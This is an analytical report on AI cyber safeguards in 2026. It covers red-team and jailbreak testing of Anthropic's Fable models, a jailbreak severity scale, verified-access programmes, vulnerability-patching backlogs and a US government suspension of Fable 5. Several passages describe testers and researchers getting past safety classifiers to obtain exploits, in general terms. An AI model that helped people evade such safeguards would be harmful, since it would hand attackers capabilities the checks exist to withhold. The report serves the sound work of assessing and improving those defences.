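In September, Anthropic reran the automated attack on Fable 5.1 and found the model about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed the test since June, removing two tasks, adding seven, upgrading the grader and giving each model eight runs. It also retested Fable 5, so the comparison between the two versions is fair, but the new scores aren't comparable with June's 5%.

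Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that in every case Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. Six produced no working exploit, and one involved only finding and patching a flaw. In the other four, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but Anthropic says the critical steps did not come from Fable 5.1.

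The testers counted 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic counted none. Anthropic may well be right, and it deserves credit for describing the cases. But its argument relies partly on expecting less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. It could have tested this on the four tasks and published the outcome.

Other attackers got less. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Using 24 pieces of code with known flaws, Gray Swan's own automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws, which the policy permits, but not to produce a working exploit. It also asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

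The robustness section of the Fable 5.1 system card includes no new bounty and no test by AISI, so the latest results from the most skilled attackers on record were for a version that was 12 weeks old. The section also doesn't repeat the standard of several days. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is weaker than its claim at the end of June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help, so a universal jailbreak that only specialists could find and use might not qualify.

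Help Net Security reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested Fable 5.2's underlying model before its release. Such tests can show what the model is able and inclined to do, but not how well Fable's classifiers resist attempts to bypass them. Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before therefore needs separate evidence.

### A scale for severity

"Critical" comes from the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published as an early draft in July 2026. Software flaws already had a common severity score but jailbreaks did not, so developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which findings were urgent. Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

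Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do as much with other tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
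| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The sum of the four scores gives a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and help with a basic database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

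Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak. The ban on lowering the level is good because a company under pressure is more likely to want it lowered than raised.

Unlike the other axes, capability gain can end the scoring on its own. If it is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that lets a model find the Log4Shell flaw today is CJS-0, but it would have scored well above zero in December 2021, when nothing else could find the flaw.

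Scoring a jailbreak against the help attackers can already get elsewhere makes sense for a single finding, because blocking help that is already available protects nobody and makes the model less useful to defenders. Over many releases, however, this baseline can rise without anyone deciding that it should. Once one company's model will help with a certain kind of attack, every later jailbreak that unlocks the same help scores zero. Each finding looks unimportant, although the public can do far more damage than a year earlier. A regulator would need to score jailbreaks against a fixed baseline as well as the moving one.

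A score can also go up, because a secret jailbreak gets the lowest mark for discoverability and that mark rises as soon as somebody publishes the jailbreak. Any CJS level should therefore be dated, and reassessed when the jailbreak or competing tools become more widely available.

Anthropic also had a stake in how the scale rates jailbreaks. It first outlined the scale in the post that announced Fable 5's return, after the government had acted on a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic said other models could find the same flaws, which would put that jailbreak at or near CJS-0. The rule may still be right, but it would be more credible if someone other than the developer measured what rival tools can do.

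CNAS suggested something like this a few days before Anthropic's outline. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. It proposes four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Three resemble Anthropic's, but depth has no exact counterpart. It describes whether a jailbreak works on a single question, a longer conversation or a long autonomous task. AISI's finding on Fable 5 is hard to describe without it, because the jailbreak worked well on single questions, sometimes on several steps and not reliably on whole attacks.

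Anthropic's own use of the CJS scale is the clearest sign of adoption so far. Its September system card lists the same four axes as the July draft. But Anthropic didn't assign a CJS level to any of the Trajectory Labs findings discussed in the card, even though they were borderline cases with disputed severity, which the scale is meant for.

### What a few days of testing can show

Suppose an expert team has the same chance of finding a serious jailbreak on every day of work, and on average needs T days. The chance that it finds nothing in t days is

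P = e^(−t/T)

If a team attacks a safeguard for three days and finds no way past it, the average time the team needs to break it could easily be as low as two days, because a team with that average would find nothing in three days 22% of the time. The result rules out only averages of a day or less with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that a safeguard holds for an average of five days would take 15 days of attack without success, or five days each by three teams working independently.

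Real attackers learn as they go, so a clean result from the first few days is even less informative. AISI progressed from single questions to several steps in about two days and was still improving its attack when Anthropic released Fable 5. A test that ends while the attackers are making progress gives a lower limit on what they can do.

The tests are harder on the safeguards than real misuse in one respect, because Anthropic invites testers to keep trying, while a criminal who triggers the classifiers hundreds of times risks losing their account. That risk matters less if the criminal can easily open another account.

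Test results go out of date sooner when models are released often. Between June and November, Anthropic changed the underlying model twice, began to allow bug finding in source code and cut the number of cyber blocks by well over half. Tests of Fable 5 at its strictest are therefore weak evidence about Fable 5.2, which has a different model and blocks less. An automated attack can be rerun quickly on each version, but a team like AISI's would have to give up the long investigations it does best if it started again every ten weeks.

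Outside reviewers can only partly fill the gap. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were but did not test the models. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July change. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but its summary does not include the numbers or methods behind that assessment.

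Attackers have to cope with frequent changes too. When Anthropic altered Fable 5's safeguards shortly before the launch, Trajectory Labs spent five days getting its Firefox method to work again. A company that updates its classifiers often can similarly delay every attacker who relies on an old jailbreak, provided the update doesn't introduce a new weakness that nobody has had time to look for.

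## Restricted versions and verified users

Safeguards that stop people from attacking software also hinder people who repair it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer less restricted versions of their models to users whose identity and work they have checked.

Both companies also want defenders to get new abilities before attackers do. If a browser maker uses a restricted model to find a flaw in April, and its users have all installed the patch by June, a criminal who gets an equally good model in July can't exploit that flaw. But this head start helps only if defenders can find the flaw, confirm that it is real, tell whoever maintains the software, write a patch and get people to install it before attackers get a similar model.

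### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected members to search their own code, test compiled programs and simulate attacks on their own systems.

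Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, because a fix in shared code also protects people outside the programme. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic declined to name the additions. However, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

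In the June announcement, Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even 100,000 would be 500 times the number in Glasswing.

In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5's capabilities available to more defenders without giving them the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, could now use Mythos 5. Anthropic reasons that the greatest danger comes from direct access, which lets a user steer the model towards an attack. Claude Security customers receive a list of flaws and proposed fixes, and cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit.

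Any business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use the product, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, without joining the verification programme. A list of flaws could still help an attacker who scans somebody else's code. Anthropic says the product is for code the customer owns, but ownership is hard to check for open-source software. The added risk is probably modest, since Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 already let the public search source code for flaws.

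### Getting verified by Anthropic

The Cyber Verification Program started in the spring with a single level of access, which offered Opus models with fewer blocks. Graham Helton, a security researcher whose work Claude had refused, recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* being approved for dual-use work a few days after registering. On 6 October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers as of Mythos 5.2.

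| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

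Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Companies supply their registration details. For Red Team access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant's job is attacking systems. An established testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own red team (staff who attack their employer's systems with permission) has to show that the employer runs a proper security programme and authorises each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government, and is moving Glasswing members into that tier.

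Much of the remaining paperwork addresses the risk that a criminal who can't pass the checks will steal the login of someone who has. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor login. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will have to use a phishing-resistant kind and give up long-lived access keys. Red Team applicants must also have background checks and company-controlled devices. But applicants only attest to these controls, so Anthropic relies heavily on their word.

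Approval lifts only the cyber blocks that the tier covers. The biology safeguards stay on, and in every tier Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Members must also let Anthropic store their data, which for Mythos models lasts the usual 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Customers who already have zero retention can keep it for internal work, so Anthropic stores no record of that work.

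Security firms need separate permission to use the models for clients. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's own staff run the model. For defensive work, it also accepts products that don't give customers direct access to the model. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, two months before Glasswing, and gave access to far more people. It argued that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, so defenders should have the best tools first. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could apply for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

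In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, the version trained to refuse less, for the highest tiers. It also warned that customers might not be able to use such models with zero data retention, particularly when they used another company's platform and OpenAI couldn't see who was asking or why.

A demonstration that OpenAI published in May with GPT-5.5-Cyber shows what each level changed. The user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but refused to run it against a live website the user named. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to attack the live site and confirmed it worked on the practice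 server.

Nothing in the user's request showed that they had the right to attack the site, so at the top level of access OpenAI relied on checking users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards. GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more skilled.

The programme is now called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI divided it into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for work such as validating exploits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or chaining exploits together. The Blue version answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, answered 95%.

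Blue users get Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, but they gained only half a percentage point. Sol probably learned to refuse such requests in training, and removing a classifier doesn't undo that. The low figure isn't a malfunction, since OpenAI doesn't intend Blue for this kind of work, but a researcher who passes the first check and expects the model to comply freely will be disappointed.

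OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November and to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI rates the model Critical and has added checks on whether its behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. By default, customers' programs can access the model only from approved networks.

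### Two ideas of who should decide

OpenAI wrote in April that it didn't consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria and automated checks instead. Anthropic had just done almost the opposite by choosing about 50 organisations itself.

The contrast is smaller than it looks because the two companies were offering different things. Most of OpenAI's verified users got fewer refusals from a model the public already had, while Glasswing members got a model nobody else could use, and a mistake in choosing them could have done much more harm. OpenAI also selected who got its more permissive models, limiting GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure and GPT-6 Cyber to "select" customers. So OpenAI applies its principle mainly to the lower tiers.

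Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, which they could not do in April. Both companies use a standard identity check for most people and review requests individually only for the riskiest work.

### What "more than 10,000 vulnerabilities" counts

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its Glasswing partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Anthropic didn't say how many had been independently confirmed or patched. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, gave one of the few detailed counts: 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

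Anthropic published much better numbers for a separate project, its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source programs. The first column of the table covers only the high- and critical-severity flaws from that scan. The second covers flaws of every severity, including those found by other Claude models, and comes from the disclosure dashboard where Anthropic (2026) now tracks the work.

| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
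|---|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

In May, reviewers found that 90.6% of the candidates they checked were real, but only 1,094, or 62.4%, deserved their high or critical rating. If the partners relied on the model's own ratings for their count, and those ratings were equally accurate, about 6,200 of the 10,000 would be serious. The partners may have checked their findings first, in which case the true figure would be higher.

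Bugs "confirmed as real" include some that somebody had already reported and some that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports in November, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them will be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because the company had found many duplicates.

VulnCheck, a firm that tracks software vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's published list and identified a flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and provided a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also pointed out missing catalogue numbers. These problems reflect on the record-keeping more than on the model, but they are a reason to treat the totals as approximate.

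OpenAI's results need the same care because reports differ on how many flaws were patched. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites one report that the owners had been told of all the flaws and that all were patched, and another that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues. International Business Times reports that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A proposed patch doesn't protect users until the maintainers accept it, so the safest conclusion is that OpenAI had written many fixes and an unknown share of them had reached users.

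### Firefox as a worked case

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has some of the best results. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had discovered 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, about 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. This case is much more convincing than the 10,000 because Mozilla fixed all the vulnerabilities counted.

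Firefox still contained undiscovered bugs after this work. In November, Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 found about twice as many as Mythos 5.1. The same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. A program can therefore be repaired for months using one company's models and still contain serious flaws that a newer or different model will find.

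Mozilla is also an unusually favourable case because it employs people to fix its browser, controls the code and can send updates directly to its users. Many widely used open-source programs depend on a few volunteers.

### Patching as the limit

Finding flaws is now faster than confirming and fixing them. In a hypothetical case, finding a flaw used to take 30 days, and confirming it, reporting it, patching it and distributing the fix took another 90. A model that finds the flaw in three days shortens the whole process from 120 days to 93, or by less than a quarter. Anthropic's own figures show a similar pattern.

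By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws not yet patched had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

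Anthropic gave several explanations in May. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so the patch count is probably too low. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly by worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. They take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also pointed out that most of the flaws were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing details. That was a reasonable explanation in May, but it no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later, though some may have been duplicates.

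In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, compared with 75 serious ones in the open-source scan. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to businesses repairing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers.

The backlog is also dangerous because Anthropic, its six outside review firms and the maintainers together hold details of thousands of unpatched flaws. Anyone who stole those records would not need a model to find the flaws. Anthropic warns that the present period, when flaws are found quickly but fixed slowly, is itself risky.

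Money and better tools can help. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software, and both companies use their models to draft fixes. But a human still has to check whether a patch breaks something else. Open-source software would probably benefit more now from extra reviewers than from another doubling in the number of flaws found.

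### Who is left out

Glasswing's selection rule favoured large organisations almost by design, since few small firms run software whose failure could harm 100 million people. Small firms do benefit when Anthropic secures the operating systems and libraries they use, but this doesn't fix flaws in code they wrote themselves or a badly configured network.

Large firms also gained commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, so the AI companies now influence which security firms succeed. The same firms often get access to more than one AI company's models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants, eight of them banks or investment firms. Five of the 17, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase, were also among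 Glasswing's eleven named outside partners.

Small testing firms can apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, but those without an accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old and have two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A new firm may struggle to win that work without the tools its larger rivals already have. Individuals can't enter the tier, so an independent researcher can use Mythos to confirm a flaw but not to develop a full exploit for it. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits of OpenAI's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

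As part of its response, OpenAI has given credits to smaller security companies such as Trail of Bits and Semgrep, and is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

Less has been done to give poorer countries access. Glasswing's June expansion covered somewhat more than 15 countries, and when Mythos 5 returned after its suspension that summer, Anthropic announced access for a set of US organisations. In October, Anthropic wrote that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. These are sensible security criteria, but they can exclude a hospital because of its country's government. This is more likely in countries on poor terms with Washington, because the US government has a role in the top tier. Anthropic says it is working with the US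 government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

Wider access makes it harder to keep attackers out. Companies can check a person's identity and qualifications, but not their intentions. If a programme admitted 5,000 people and 99.9% of them were honest, five attackers would have the tools. The companies say they can monitor verified users, limit what each tier permits and withdraw access. Verification should also deter some attackers, because those who have submitted photo ID are easier to find afterwards. None of these measures works well against a skilled insider who does ordinary work most of the time.

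Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals. For now, an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic will also decide the new application.

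## When governments intervene in a release

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign user. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to design a voluntary system for testing the most capable models before release. They had 60 days, so the system did not exist when Anthropic launched the two models on 9 June. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the government had told Anthropic the launch would be the order's first test case.

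Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

On Friday 12 June, officials began calling Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call, officials asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes but gave no details. The formal order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred "any foreign national" from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available.

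Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two products, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. This order makes sense if the government was worried about foreign users, because Anthropic could check a list of American organisations but not the general public. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5.

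### The government's account and Anthropic's

A senior official, whom Fox Business did not name, blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The official said the company dismissed the first warnings and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat, and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. That fits both accounts, since a company can offer to fix a flaw and still refuse to withdraw the product.

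The two sides also disagreed about how bad the flaw was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. It found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

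Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, based on what is publicly known. It named the models it compared, while the government published neither its order nor its evidence. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, also thought well of the safeguards. But Anthropic's reply covers only the Amazon report, and neither side has described what the other five companies found.

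The fix also suggests that the danger was small. Anthropic's new classifier sends such requests to Opus 4.8, which the company says can find the same flaws, so attackers lost very little capability.

The complaint about Anthropic's manner deserves more attention than the story about the retreat. Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that some jailbreaks would succeed, and relied on finding and closing them fast. If it was slow to take a report seriously, it was failing at something its safety argument depended on. But only anonymous sources have spoken about this, and they contradict each other.

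Outsiders disagreed about whose fault it was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the order "simply cartoonish". Ball couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it eventually. Girnus has a point, but Anthropic's warnings were about the model without its safeguards, and the order also removed the version with them.

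### The legal basis

Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods, software and knowledge abroad. The government did not publish the order, so lawyers had to infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. That law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has fairly regularly sent these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China.

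Those letters usually concern particular customers, but the Anthropic order covered every non-American, which Just Security calls unprecedented. Nobody outside the government knows whether Commerce used the part of the law that covers weapons of mass destruction or, if it did, how it connected those weapons with a model that finds software flaws.

The order also applied inside the United States, where export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that this rule could apply to a company whose foreign employees use a restricted model indirectly, through an office tool that calls it. Anthropic's customers receive the model's answers but not its weights, so the order in effect treated using an online service as an export. Greenberg Traurig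 knows of no earlier case in which the US used export controls against a particular frontier model.

The executive order signed ten days earlier states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. That doesn't make the export order unlawful, because the executive order also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The government could therefore still stop a model under an older statute.

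Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The evidence is circumstantial, and it became weaker later in June, when the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. The company supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything. That is probably true, since no developer has a model that resists every narrow jailbreak.

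### What Anthropic promised

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its technical staff will work alongside the government's testers on these models. Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.

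Much of this extends work Anthropic was already doing. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The government ordered the model off the market anyway. More testing alone would not have prevented the order, because the government and Anthropic had never agreed which findings would justify stopping a model. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic proposed at the same time addresses that problem better than the extra access does.

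The promise of early access also doesn't cover every launch. It applies only to models that "materially" advance the frontier, and Anthropic doesn't say who decides which ones do. Most of its releases are cheaper models or modest upgrades. Opus 5, released three weeks after the promise, was no better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so it didn't advance the frontier in that respect, but it gave the public nearly the same capability.

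### The executive order and its unpublished framework

The 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the standards agency NIST.

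Everything else is voluntary for developers. They can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

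The order also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Other officials must make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. These defensive measures have received less attention than the testing, but they address the shortage of patches more directly.

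The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August, the day Axios published *Scoop* (2026). They said that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

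Companies also learned that the government wanted to receive models as close to launch as possible, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. This timing lets testers examine something close to what customers will get, but any serious problem then comes to light when the developer is most eager to launch.

There is good reason to keep the test secret, because a developer who knew it could train a model to do well or badly on it. The order classifies the test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is a weak justification for hiding which kinds of model the rules cover and what a developer has to do. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains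 hidden*) and a month later (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the document published, and that officials largely left developers of open models out of the briefings. Some of these developers worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. Others expect to gain because they avoid the review. Both could be right, since a bank might want official reassurance while a start-up might want the newest model quickly.

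### What a 30-day review does to the pace

A government review delays each launch, but it doesn't have to make launches less frequent. Suppose a company finishes a model every 70 days, and the government then tests each one for 30 days. Launches that would have fallen on days 0, 70 and 140 instead fall on days 30, 100 and 170. They are still 70 days apart because the company builds the next model while the government tests the previous one. The public gets each model 30 days later, and defenders with early access get a 30-day head start.

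The gap between releases would grow if testers found problems that took engineers away from the next model. The reported limit on employees' access could also lengthen the gap, even if every model passed its review, because developers now use their best models to help build the next ones.

### OpenAI's staged launch, and the others

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. Quartz (2026) reports that the model went to 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

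OpenAI's safety framework did not require a staggered release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the series, was below the company's Critical level. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't finish one. OpenAI complied, although it said staggering the release was not its preferred way to launch.

The government dropped the restrictions about two weeks later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, quotes a White House official who objected to the phrase "green light" because OpenAI didn't need permission. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, gives 9 July as the date of the general release. The official was right that the text of the executive order didn't require permission. But OpenAI had just seen the government remove its main rival's best model from the market, and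 few companies would treat a request as optional after that.

The delay may have done OpenAI little harm, because the company had already planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch. The government therefore mainly influenced who could use the model in the meantime.

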